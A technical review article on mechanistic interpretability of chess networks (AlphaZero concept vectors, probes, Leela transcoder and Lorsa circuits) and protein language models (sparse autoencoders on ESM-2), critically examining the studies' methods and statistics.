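For instance, let v be (1, 1) and k be 1, with (1, 0) as the human direction and (0.6, 0.8) as AlphaZero's. The human direction leaves an error of 1 and AlphaZero's leaves 0.04, so the novelty score is 0.96. Schut and colleagues kept a vector only if its novelty score was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Of 1,000 initial vectors, about 17 would pass both filters.

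This score measures novelty relative to the games people play, which can differ from what they know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky in a timed game. The comparison also somewhat favours AlphaZero, because the vectors come from positions in its games. The score is still a useful filter, since it rejected over a quarter of the vectors despite this advantage.

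### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the surviving concepts. They recruited four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

Each player solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each round had four puzzles for each of the player's three or four concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

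| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last player's gain as 6%, which would be right if the final score were 7 of 16.) Together, the players went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

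Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If eight whole-number gains, three ties and two losses add up to 11 puzzles, the ordinary standard error over the 13 concepts is at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than seven. A simpler test ignores the ties and the size of each change. If gains and losses were equally likely, there would be about a 5% chance of eight or more gains out of ten, and an 11% chance of a split at least that uneven in either direction. So the players probably did improve, but the evidence is much weaker than the published standard error suggests.

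It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. The study compared each player only with their own earlier score, and no grandmaster studied solutions for unrelated concepts as a control. The students in the teachability test had such a control, and the prototypes also improved their play on random positions. The grandmasters may similarly have learned something general, such as that the answer was often a quiet, odd-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that such experienced players already look for non-obvious ideas. A better design would teach each player some concepts and also test them on concepts they had not been taught.

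People can learn from engines without concept vectors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about AI systems, cites a finding by Shin and co-workers that Go players improved after seeing unconventional moves from superhuman programs. Some of the grandmasters' gain could also come from seeing an engine's moves.

A different objection, in the Lichess post, is that the grandmasters may have known the concepts but missed the moves because they calculate less well than AlphaZero. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first played it to g5, so that Black would chase it away by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. Provoking a weakness like this is a familiar idea, but it is strong here because of a long variation in which White gives up the queen. That variation works with the pawn on h6 and loses with the pawn on h7.

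This objection explains the low initial scores well, but it explains the improvement less well, because a dozen or so worked examples are unlikely to make a world-class player much better at calculating. The examples might lead the player to calculate moves that he or she would otherwise dismiss, but that would be general priming again.

The concepts are hard to describe even when players seem to learn them. Schut and colleagues say that the concept behind the bishop puzzle involves using tactical threats to achieve strategic aims, often by improving the placement of pieces. They concede that it may not be clear what this puzzle has in common with another for the same concept. One grandmaster's score on puzzles for this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. This is encouraging, but it is far too little evidence to show that the examples share one idea.

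*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) offers a stricter test of descriptions, scoring an explanation of a chess move by how well the motifs it mentions generalise to new positions. Language models did surprisingly poorly when asked directly, often because they relied on superficial observations. Their average score nearly tripled when they looked for properties that appeared after one move but not after the alternative. This is similar to comparing two lines of search, except that every property must be expressible in words from the start.

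The grandmasters' results do not show how common unteachable concepts are, because the teachability filter discards any concept a student network cannot learn. The lack of a gain on five concepts also does not show that people cannot learn them, because each round has only four puzzles, so one lucky guess changes the score by 25 percentage points.

### What this means for sparse autoencoders

Schut and colleagues find one direction at a time from pairs of lines of play that AlphaZero's search has already ranked. Their method is not a sparse autoencoder (SAE), because it does not try to reconstruct the activations. *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, groups their work with other methods that find directions from contrasting pairs, including one used to look for truth in language models.

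The results give some support to an assumption that SAEs also rely on. If a direction can pick out positions that teach a grandmaster something, at least some unfamiliar knowledge probably has a roughly linear representation. This supports only the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, because Schut and colleagues searched only for linear concepts and note that they may have missed others.

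The results do not show that an SAE would find the same directions. An SAE uses its limited number of active latents for whatever reduces reconstruction error most. A subtle plan may decide a game while hardly changing the activations, so leaving it out would barely increase the error. Comparing pairs of lines focuses the method on differences that matter for the choice of move, but also makes it unsuitable for listing everything a network represents.

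One could test the overlap directly by training an SAE on the same layer and measuring how close each taught vector is to its nearest latent. DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code, but Leela Chess Zero, an open-source reimplementation, would be a practical substitute. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) has already extracted sparse features from Leela. The teachability test would also work on SAE latents, including those nobody can name.

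### When human concepts fade in later layers

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) draw conclusions from what their probes failed to find, whereas the approaches so far looked for something in the network. They studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. Unlike AlphaZero, it had an indirect source of human chess knowledge, because it learned from Stockfish's evaluations.

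Lomasov and colleagues probed four of the model's 18 layers for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away). In layers 2 to 5, the probes were roughly 70 to 85% accurate, depending on the concept and type of probe. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50 to 65%, where 50% is chance. They conclude that the later layers drift towards "alien representations".

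They also tested the concepts in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank so that memorised openings don't help. They collected 240 positions, 40 for each concept, and had strong players label them. The table shows the published accuracies averaged over the six concepts.

| Probe | Train and test on standard chess | Train on standard, test on Chess960 | Train and test on Chess960 |
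|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse concept vector | 82% | 74% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 77% | 69% | 65% |
| Small neural network | 62% | 55% | 60% |

Accuracy fell for every concept and every probe when the test positions changed to Chess960, so the drop is probably real. The paper summarises the drop as 10 to 20%, but it averages only 7 or 8 percentage points. For control of the centre, the accuracy of logistic regression fell by less than 2 points.

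Lomasov and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract concepts, but the probe could also be the cause. A probe trained on standard chess can learn to detect anything that happens to accompany a knight outpost there, such as a typical pawn formation. It will then fail in Chess960 even if the network represents outposts equally well in both games. Training the probe on Chess960 avoids this problem but leaves too little data. With 40 positive examples and five-fold cross-validation, each probe is trained on about 32 of them, and the activations have 1,024 entries, so low accuracy is to be expected.

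The neural probe gives clearer evidence that the probes were weak. Logistic regression reads the activation r at a single token, the one for the chosen move. The neural probe reads all 79 tokens, whose activations form the table R:

S(R) = σ(v₂·ReLU(Rᵀv₁ + b₁) + b₂)

Here σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. If v₁ selects only the move token and b₁ is large enough that the ReLU never sets its input to zero, this becomes σ(v₂·r + a constant), which is logistic regression. The neural probe can therefore do anything the logistic one can, yet it scored 14 points lower on standard chess. It failed to use information that was present in r, perhaps because it overfitted or because the penalty on its weights was too strong.

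Even the ranking of the other two probes may be misleading. The sparse concept vector, adapted from Schut and colleagues' method, has no threshold for deciding whether a concept is present, so its accuracy is presumably the share of pairs in which the position with the concept scores higher. Ordering a pair is easier than labelling a single position. If the scores for positions with and without the concept follow bell curves of equal width, a probe that labels 77% of positions correctly will order about 85% of pairs correctly, which would be enough to explain the concept vector's lead.

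*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists two standing difficulties with probes, which are that they need carefully chosen data and that they detect correlations rather than causes. Both apply to the early layers here. Lomasov and colleagues report no results for the raw input or for an untrained network, the two controls that McGrath and colleagues used. High accuracy in layer 2 may mean only that the concept is easy to work out from the arrangement of the pieces. If so, it would be wrong to say that the early layers represent human concepts and the later ones lose them.

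Even if better probes also showed that human concepts become harder to read in later layers, this would not necessarily mean that non-human concepts had replaced them. The network might use an outpost to judge that a knight move is strong and then keep only the judgement, so that the outpost could no longer be read from later layers. AlphaZero's piece imbalance score may be an example. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) also reports distinct phases of computation in Leela, which could likewise change what is readable from one layer to the next.

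Human concepts don't always become harder to detect in deeper layers. In AlphaZero, where the probes had far more training data, accuracy for most concepts levelled off and did not fall afterwards, and accuracy for threats of checkmate rose throughout the network. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which the board could be read more accurately from deeper layers of an Othello network.

Tests of a similar network also suggest that it does more than memorise. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a chess transformer with 270 million parameters and tested it on positions very unlike its training data. It consistently chose legal moves and found good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. In Chess960 it adapted its strategy to a basic extent but played worse than engines that search explicitly. The network must have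 learned something more general than standard positions, but its moves alone cannot show whether it uses human concepts to find them.

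## Tracing the computation of a chess transformer

Moves and probes give only indirect evidence of how a chess network computes its choice, so some researchers intervene on its activations instead. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (April 2026), Lin and colleagues do this for a Leela Chess Zero network, using sparse dictionaries for every layer. They argue that dictionaries can find "features that do not correspond to predefined human concepts", so their work is a good test of whether circuits can reveal unfamiliar reasoning.

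### Earlier evidence of look-ahead

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) had already traced a small part of Leela's computation without a dictionary. The paper studied an earlier version of Leela's policy network, a transformer that outputs move probabilities without any search. The transformer treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so each square has its own activations in each of the 15 layers.

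In one of the puzzles Jenner and colleagues used, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook move before it plays the knight move. To test this, they also ran the network on a slightly altered position, such as one with a piece missing, and copied the activations of a single square from that run into the original run. This method, *activation patching*, measures how much the choice of move depends on the information at that square.

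Across 22,500 puzzles, patching the target square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the target of the first move, the largest effect from any other square averaged 0.55. One attention head often carried information from the target of the second move back to the target of the first. A probe predicted the target square of the second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

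Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, so the results apply to sharp positions where look-ahead is especially useful. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports that the same network can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but that this depends heavily on the position.

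This approach needs a hypothesis about where to look. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network represents future moves at the squares they involve, and confirmed it. Patching also replaces everything the network represents at a square, so it can't show which part of that information mattered. A feature dictionary could help with both problems, provided it covers attention as well as the feed-forward blocks.

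### A dictionary for attention

In Leela, the feed-forward blocks process each square separately, so a bishop on d3 can affect the activations on h7 only through attention. For each square i, an attention head computes weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to 1 over all squares j, and uses them to mix information from those squares.

Attention heads can be as hard to interpret as neurons. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, cite a study of GPT-2 in which researchers failed to interpret more than 90% of the heads. They suspect that heads share several functions between them, as neurons do in superposition. Their solution, *Lorsa*, replaces the heads in a layer with thousands of much narrower ones. Each narrow head reads one number from every square and writes along one direction:

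- reading: vⱼ = w · xⱼ
- value at square i: zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ
- output at square i: zᵢ d

Here xⱼ is the activation at square j, w is the direction the head reads along, and d is the direction it writes along. Only the K heads with the largest values contribute at each square. Training adjusts the heads until their combined output matches that of the original attention layer. Lorsa therefore works much like a transcoder, with each narrow head acting as a latent.

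For example, suppose a Lorsa latent on h7 gives d3 a weight of 0.8 and spreads the other 0.2 over the remaining squares. If it reads 5 on d3 and 0 everywhere else, its value on h7 is 0.8 × 5 = 4. We can then tell that the information on h7 came from d3.

Lin and colleagues trained a transcoder and a Lorsa module for each of the 15 layers of BT4, a newer Leela network. Each module has 16,384 latents, up to 30 of which can be active on each square. That makes 491,520 latents in total and up to 57,600 active ones in a position, if we count each square separately. The modules explain more than 60% of the variance of the outputs they imitate, but some attention modules in the middle layers explain only slightly more than that. The latents may therefore miss part of the computation.

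Three chess players, rated above 1000, 2000 and 2100, scored samples of latents and ordinary neurons from 1 to 5:

| Unit | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder latent | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Lorsa latent | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Neuron | 2.05 | 1.45 |

Lorsa might have done better if the players had also seen which squares the information came from. The large gap between latents and neurons shows that dictionaries produce units that people recognise more easily. But a latent for a concept that none of the three players knew would probably have looked inconsistent to them, so a high average is not evidence of non-human concepts.

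### From latents to a pathway

To find out which active latents matter for a particular move, Lin and colleagues change one latent's contribution to the activation h and let the rest of the network run as usual:

h′ = h + α z d

With α = −1, this removes the contribution zd. With α = −2, it removes the contribution and adds an equal amount in the opposite direction. The latent's effect on a move m is the change in its probability:

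effect = P(m | h′) − P(m | h)

In the case below, they keep the 200 latents with the largest effects. They remove each one in turn and draw an arrow from it to any later latent whose value changes by more than about 10%. They call the resulting circuit a *reasoning pathway*.

This method avoids a weakness of the transcoder formula given earlier, which holds attention fixed. The original network recomputes its attention after every change, so the measured effects include any changes in attention. But the method tests latents one at a time. If two latents carry the same information, removing only one may change very little, and the pathway can leave out both.

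### A checkmate that the network underrates

The main example is a position in which White can checkmate in one move by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen (Qxh7+). White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7, and Black's knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from capturing it. BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, but here it gives the mate a probability of only 28.8%. It gives 35.8% to capturing the knight with a pawn (fxg7+) and 26.1% to a queen capture on d7 (Qxd7).

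| Intervention | Probability of Qxh7+ |
|---|---|
| None | 28.75% |
| Cut the attention from d3 to h7 in three bishop latents | 23.35% |
| Steer the same three latents with α = −2 | 0.7% |
| Copy a rook-defence latent from g7 to h7 | 9.32% |
| Remove the latent for White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Take the g2 pawn off the board | 91.7% |

The three bishop latents are Lorsa latents in layers 1, 7 and 8 that carry information from d3 to h7. Cutting all three connections together lowers the probability of the mate by only 5.4 percentage points, although there is no mate without the bishop. Lin and colleagues attribute the small effect to redundancy across layers, and they show that the three latents write in similar directions. But that similarity can't explain the small effect, because all three connections were cut. Other latents, or the part of the computation that the dictionary misses, must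 carry the rest of the information.

The stronger steering is harder to interpret. If removing the bishop information lowers the mate's probability by 5.4 points, doubling the effect would leave it at about 18%, but it fell to 0.7%. The reversed signal may have cancelled what other latents wrote in the same direction, as Lin and colleagues' explanation would predict, or it may have produced activations too unusual for the network to work properly. Steering random directions by the same amount would help distinguish these explanations. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, ran such a control on Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves at a given skill level. They used positions that the network gets right only at its higher skill settings. At the lowest settings, steering latents related to human chess concepts raised its accuracy from 14.4% to 42.7%, while random steering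 raised it only to 16.3%.

I find the rook experiment more convincing. The latent responds to squares that an opposing rook defends along its rank, and it is active on g7 but not on h7. Copying its value from g7 to h7 imitates a position in which the rook does defend the pawn, so the mate should become less attractive, and it does. Four attack-related latents on h7 in later layers also fall to zero. The change is fairly natural because the network itself produced the copied value on a neighbouring square. Still, any large disturbance on h7 in the first layer might deactivate later latents there, so copying an unrelated latent would have been a useful comparison.

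The g2 pawn has the largest effect. Removing its latent changes the network's choice in almost exactly the same way as removing the pawn itself, which is strong evidence that the latent carries the network's information about the pawn. Lin and colleagues go further and conclude that the network underrates the mate because it gives too much weight to defence. In their account, the pawn makes White's queen and king seem secure, which favours a cautious move.

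This account has little support. One step in it is a latent for queen exchanges, whose value drops by 37% when the pawn latent is removed. Steering the queen-exchange latent with α = −2 raises the probability of the mating move by only 3.6 percentage points, while removing the pawn latent raises it by 62. The same steering raises the probability of Qxd7 by 2 points, but removing the pawn latent lowers it from 26.1% to 0.3%. The pawn latent can't act mainly through the queen-exchange latent if the two interventions change Qxd7 in opposite directions.

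The network gives each move a raw score, then converts the scores to probabilities. Without the pawn latent, the score of the mate rises by 1.5, while those of fxg7+ and Qxd7 fall by 3.1 and 4.2. The mate therefore becomes more probable mostly because the other moves' scores fall. Ordinary chess reasoning might explain this drop. The g2 pawn shields White's king and protects the queen on h3, so the other moves may simply be riskier without it.

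A larger study makes the general idea more plausible. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek fed the activations from each layer of the earlier Leela network into its output stage to see which move it would have chosen at that point. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final output did not. Late layers increasingly favoured safe play, and steering against this preference recovered 71.7% of the solutions. So Leela can find a winning move and then replace it with a safer one, although this does not confirm the proposed chain of latents in the Qxh7+ position.

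### How much two pathways share

Lin and colleagues also compare the pathways of the two most probable moves in many positions. They take the 100 most influential latents for each move and compute:

overlap = |V₁ ∩ V₂| / |V₁ ∪ V₂|

The sets of latents for two candidate moves overlap by 7.05% on average, or about 13 shared latents, compared with 0.17% for randomly chosen latents. The overlap rises to 13.7% when both moves start from the same square. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel.

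The design of the output stage could account for some of this. It scores a move from the activations on its source and target squares, so moves between different squares will depend on partly different latents. The overlap is lowest, at 1.63%, in positions where the first move leads by at least 80 percentage points. But the second move then has a probability of at most 10%, and Lin and colleagues concentrate on moves above 25% because less probable ones are noisier. Noise in the lists of latents could therefore also explain the low overlap in these positions.

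A pathway describes one position in one network, and it may not hold even in that network under different conditions. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed attention heads one at a time from Maia-3, a successor to Maia-2. The heads that mattered for a knight fork were on average 0.88 layers deeper at a skill setting of 2500 than at 700, although the weights and positions stayed the same.

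### Looking for non-human reasoning

Lin and colleagues check the meanings of 21 latents with hand-written rules. They calculate precision and recall over individual squares.

| Rule for the latent | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Squares within reach of own bishop (layer 8) | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Squares an opposing rook defends along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
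| Opposing queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Pawn capture that gives check or attacks the queen | 74.0% | 7.7% |
| Squares of the same colour as own king's square | 100% | 8.6% |

All of these rules use human chess concepts, so the table, like the board scores, can't show that other latents track unfamiliar properties. Some labels also imply more than their rules test. For example, one latent in the Qxh7+ pathway is labeled "checkmate target", but its rule only tests whether a queen or rook could give check on that square, and the rule holds for only 64.5% of the latent's active squares.

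Precision near 70% is still informative for a rare event such as a mating threat. Lin and colleagues attribute many of the errors to weak activations on irrelevant squares, which they count as false positives if they exceed 10% of the latent's maximum. The low recall is a bigger problem. It reduces the mating-threat latent's F1 score, the measure used earlier for board properties, to only 0.17.

Feature splitting, in which several narrow latents share one broad concept, could explain the low recall. But it can leave open what each narrow latent responds to. The latent for squares of the king's colour is active on only about one in twelve of the squares that fit its rule, and the rule does not explain which ones. The missing condition could be an ordinary detail that nobody tested, an unfamiliar concept or an accident of training.

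The choice of data also makes unfamiliar concepts harder to find. Lin and colleagues trained their dictionaries on positions from Lichess games between people, whereas Schut and colleagues searched for new concepts in AlphaZero's own games. Patterns that arise mainly when engines play each other may be too rare in the Lichess data for a dictionary to learn a latent for them.

The most promising example is a middlegame position in which BT4 correctly sacrifices a piece by playing its knight to e5. Lin and colleagues note that even strong players, including their 2100-rated annotator, may miss this move. Yet according to their reading of the pathway, the sacrifice opens a file for the rook, prepares a queen attack on f7 and helps to develop the bishop, all ideas that any club player would understand. The pathway may combine familiar considerations unusually well, which would make it a non-human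 concept only in the mildest sense. The annotators may also have described the parts they recognised and missed the rest, since BT4 beat the same 2100-rated player 5–0 without search.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some latents remain uninterpretable and suggest several possible causes, including reconstruction error and people's limited understanding of chess positions. Unexplained latents would be better evidence of non-human concepts if they were rare in networks that imitate people.

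In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) provide a rough comparison. They trained a dictionary on Maia-3, a model that learned to predict moves in human games. The dictionary is a *cross-layer transcoder* covering the feed-forward blocks of two layers, and a latent in the first can contribute to the output of both. They tried to label the first 20 latents from each layer, which is close to a random sample because the order is arbitrary. They list results for 38 of these, marking six as not interpretable and a seventh as not fully interpretable. Some of the other labels look forced, such as "either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option".

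Nearly one latent in five had no clear label even in Maia-3, a network built to play like people. Maia-3 could still have non-human concepts, because a network may predict human moves by non-human means. But the result suggests that unexplained latents are also common for reasons other than non-human concepts. Lin and colleagues publish no similar sample for BT4, so we can't tell whether the stronger network has more unexplained latents.

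Another option is to train the dictionary itself to look for plans. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, combined an SAE with the comparison of good and bad lines that Schut and colleagues used. Each input joined the activations for a starting position with those for a later position, from either the best line or a worse one. Poupart divided the latents into a common group c and a distinguishing group d, and added this penalty to the usual SAE loss:

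‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The plus and minus signs mark the better and worse lines, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The first term pushes the common latents to have the same values in both lines. The second penalises any distinguishing latent that is active in both. If d⁺ is (2, 0) and d⁻ is (0, 5), the second term is zero, but if d⁻ is (1, 5), the second term is 2.

The idea suits the search for new strategies, but the results were weak. A probe on the distinguishing latents identified positions from the better line with an F1 score of 0.57, barely more than the 0.54 for the common latents. Training had explicitly rewarded this separation, so the small difference suggests that the distinguishing latents probably captured little of what made one line better. Poupart illustrates two hand-picked distinguishing latents, which seem to represent piece protection and rook threats.

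Lin and colleagues' pathways could support a better test, because ablation measures a latent's effect whether or not anyone can name it. One could take the 200 latents behind a strong but surprising move, count those with no convincing label, and compare the effects of that group with the effects of the labelled latents. Lin and colleagues report neither the count nor the comparison, and all the latents they discuss in their case studies have human chess descriptions.

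## Protein language models and the features biology has not labelled

Researchers have counted the unlabelled latents in protein networks, which Lin and colleagues did not do for chess. In one of the first large dictionaries for such a network, fewer than a fifth of the latents matched a label in a standard database. Some of the others may respond to parts of proteins whose function is unknown, and laboratory experiments could in principle test this. Because the database is incomplete, a poor match may reflect missing labels rather than a bad latent.

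### Guessing hidden amino acids

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, one for each of about twenty kinds of amino acid, and call each position a residue. Protein language models learn from these strings alone. Most of the studies below use ESM-2, a family of transformers trained to fill in gaps. The training procedure hides about 15% of the residues in a sequence, and the model has to predict them from the rest. If M is the set of hidden positions and sᵢ is the amino acid at position i, training minimises:

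loss = −Σ (i in M) log p(sᵢ | visible residues)

For example, the protein collagen has a glycine (G) at every third position. If the visible part of a sequence is "GPPGPP_PP", a good model gives glycine a high probability in the gap.

Other gaps depend on residues far away in the chain. Two residues that touch in the folded protein often change together during evolution, because a mutation in one can make a matching change in the other useful. A model that has seen many related sequences can use one residue to guess the other. *From conservation scores to language models*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of attention in protein models and reports that up to 63% of strong attention weights connect residues close together in space, compared with 1.3% expected by chance.

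Protein language models train on sequences produced by evolution, without biologists' labels. They can learn any regularity that helps them fill a gap in a sequence, whether or not it has a name. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) start from a systematic error in which ESM-2 predicted well-formed structures for fragments of proteins. They argue that the model relies on patterns that recur in related proteins. A latent could therefore track a trace of common ancestry that helps prediction but has no function in the cell. This would be a real feature of the network, but not the kind of discovery biologists hope for.

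### Matching latents to a database

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained SAEs on all six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters. Each layer's activations have 320 entries, and each SAE has 10,240 latents. The paper compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a protein database that experts annotate by hand. The concepts include binding sites, short sequence motifs and domains, which are larger sections of a protein that usually fold as a unit.

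As with the knight on f3, the ordinary F1 score penalises narrow latents. One latent responds to just two residues in a domain found in enzymes called tyrosine recombinases. It is active in all 45 such domains in the test set and nowhere else, so its precision is 1. But the domains are hundreds of residues long, so its recall is 0.011 and its F1 only 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore count precision by residue and recall by domain:

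- precision = correct active residues / all active residues
- recall = domains with at least one correct active residue / all domains

The recombinase latent now scores 1.0. This scoring is fair to narrow latents, but a high score no longer shows that a latent represents the whole domain, because several latents can each get full credit for a different residue in it.

Simon and Zou tested every pair of latent and concept at five activation thresholds, about 22 million comparisons per layer, so some pairs would score well by chance. They therefore counted a match only if its F1 exceeded 0.5 in two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. The table gives the highest counts for any layer.

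| | Neurons | SAE latents | SAE latents, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 320 | 10,240 | 10,240 |
| Units that match a concept | 46 | 2,548 | 0 |
| Different concepts matched | 15 | 143 | 0 |

Comparing 46 neurons with 2,548 latents exaggerates the difference, because there are 32 times as many latents as neurons. The matches make up 14% of neurons and 25% of latents. The number of different concepts matched is more informative, and so is the control with shuffled weights, which shows that a large dictionary does not produce matches by itself. But the shuffled network did yield hundreds of latents for individual amino acid types, so a latent that only detects cysteine is weak evidence of what ESM-2 learned.

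The dictionary still misses about two thirds of the 433 concepts, perhaps partly because the network is small. According to the revised abstract of *InterPLM*, an ESM-2 model with 650 million parameters captures substantially more.

### Helices, families and narrow latents

Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, studied that larger model with TopK SAEs and built a viewer called InterProt to inspect the latents. Many latents respond to features a biologist would recognise, but are more specific than expected. For the alpha helix, a common spiral shape, they found separate latents for the start of a helix, for helices buried inside the protein and for helices of a certain length. Simon and Zou found something similar in kinases, a large class of enzymes, where three latents respond to slightly different regions around the same binding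 site.

Other latents respond mainly to one protein family, a group of proteins with a common ancestor. One activates strongly on the central helix of beta-lactamases but hardly at all on similar helices in other proteins. Adams and colleagues call a latent family-specific if its activation predicts family membership with an F1 score above 0.7. These latents were most common in the early to middle layers, and ESM-2 appears to use them. When Adams and colleagues steered one, the predicted sequence changed least at the positions conserved within the family.

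The number of family-specific latents depends on the SAE as well as on ESM-2. It increased when fewer latents could be active per residue and when the dictionary was larger. This number therefore can't be taken as the number of families that ESM-2 represents.

People also seem to find the latents easier to interpret than neurons. According to Deep Paper, a site that summarises research papers, experts in a blinded comparison rated roughly 80% of the InterProt latents interpretable and very few of the neurons. This figure is second-hand, so it is less certain than those above.

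### How gaps in the labels distort the scores

Suppose a latent is active on 100 residues. The database labels 60 of them as binding sites, another 30 are binding sites that nobody has labelled, and the last 10 are not binding sites. The measured precision is 60/100 = 0.6, but the true precision is 90/100 = 0.9.

More generally, let q be the true precision and c the share of the latent's correct hits that the database labels. Then:

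measured precision = q × c

In the example, the measured precision is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. A latent with a true precision of 0.6 would get the same score if the labels were complete. If biologists have never noticed the property, c is 0, so the measured precision is 0 whatever the latent's true precision.

Adding missing labels can leave recall unchanged if the gaps are random. Suppose the database labels 80 of 120 real sites, and the latent finds three quarters of both the labelled and the unlabelled ones, along with 10 false positives. Adding the missing labels leaves its recall at 0.75 but raises the ordinary F1 from 0.67 to 0.82.

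Gaps in biological labels are rarely random, because researchers study some proteins far more than others. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that the main curated collection of short motifs in eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi) held only about 350 motifs as of 2025, and that models trained on such collections inherit their bias. Uneven labels can even make a latent look better than it is. If two families have 100 sites each and annotators have covered only one, a latent that finds 90 sites in that family and none in the other has a measured recall of 0.9 but a true recall of 0.45.

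One remedy would be to test a random sample of the unlabelled hits. If a biologist tests 20 of the 40 in the example and finds that 15 are real, the estimate is that 30 of the 40 are real, which gives the true precision of 0.9. The estimate would be rough with so few tests, but it would not depend on which examples a researcher found most striking.

### Labels that latents helped to restore

Simon and Zou looked at some apparent errors and found that the Swiss-Prot database was incomplete. One latent responds to a single conserved residue in the Nudix box, a motif that binds a metal ion. Every protein that activated it strongly had a Nudix label except one. The region around the residue that activated the latent in that protein closely resembled the labelled motifs, and the protein's entry in InterPro, which combines several protein databases, mentioned a Nudix motif.

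A second latent is active across about 80 residues in the peptidase S1 domain, which occurs in certain protein-cutting enzymes. It was also active in a protein that lacked the Swiss-Prot label for the domain but had the InterPro one. In both cases, the InterPro label shows that the protein contains the motif or domain, but not that it lies exactly where the latent is active.

In Simon and Zou's third example, a latent responds to certain residues in bacterial glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. These residues are next to known binding sites for a sugar compound and for magnesium. Only one of the proteins had labels for these sites, so Simon and Zou used the latent to suggest where the sites are in the others. They note that these suggestions still need validation.

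The first two cases show that a latent can reveal real gaps in Swiss-Prot, but another database already contained the missing facts. Reviewers of the *InterPLM* preprint asked whether BLAST, a standard tool for finding similar sequences, would have suggested the same label. This objection is reasonable because a biologist with an unlabelled protein would normally run BLAST first. Simon and Zou say that apparent errors "often indicate missing annotations", but three selected latents can't show how often this happens.

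The same problem affects searches for new proteins. About half the genes of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have no known function. *Most phage “dark matter” proteins aren’t new*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a search of these genes with a protein language model. Most of the proteins had seemed new only because the usual annotation tools had failed to identify them. Similarly, an unlabelled latent may represent a familiar concept that nobody has recorded for the right proteins.

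### Descriptions written by language models

Since so few matched Swiss-Prot, Simon and Zou asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general language model, to describe 1,200 latents. They scored each description by how well Claude could use it to predict the latent's highest activation in other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72.

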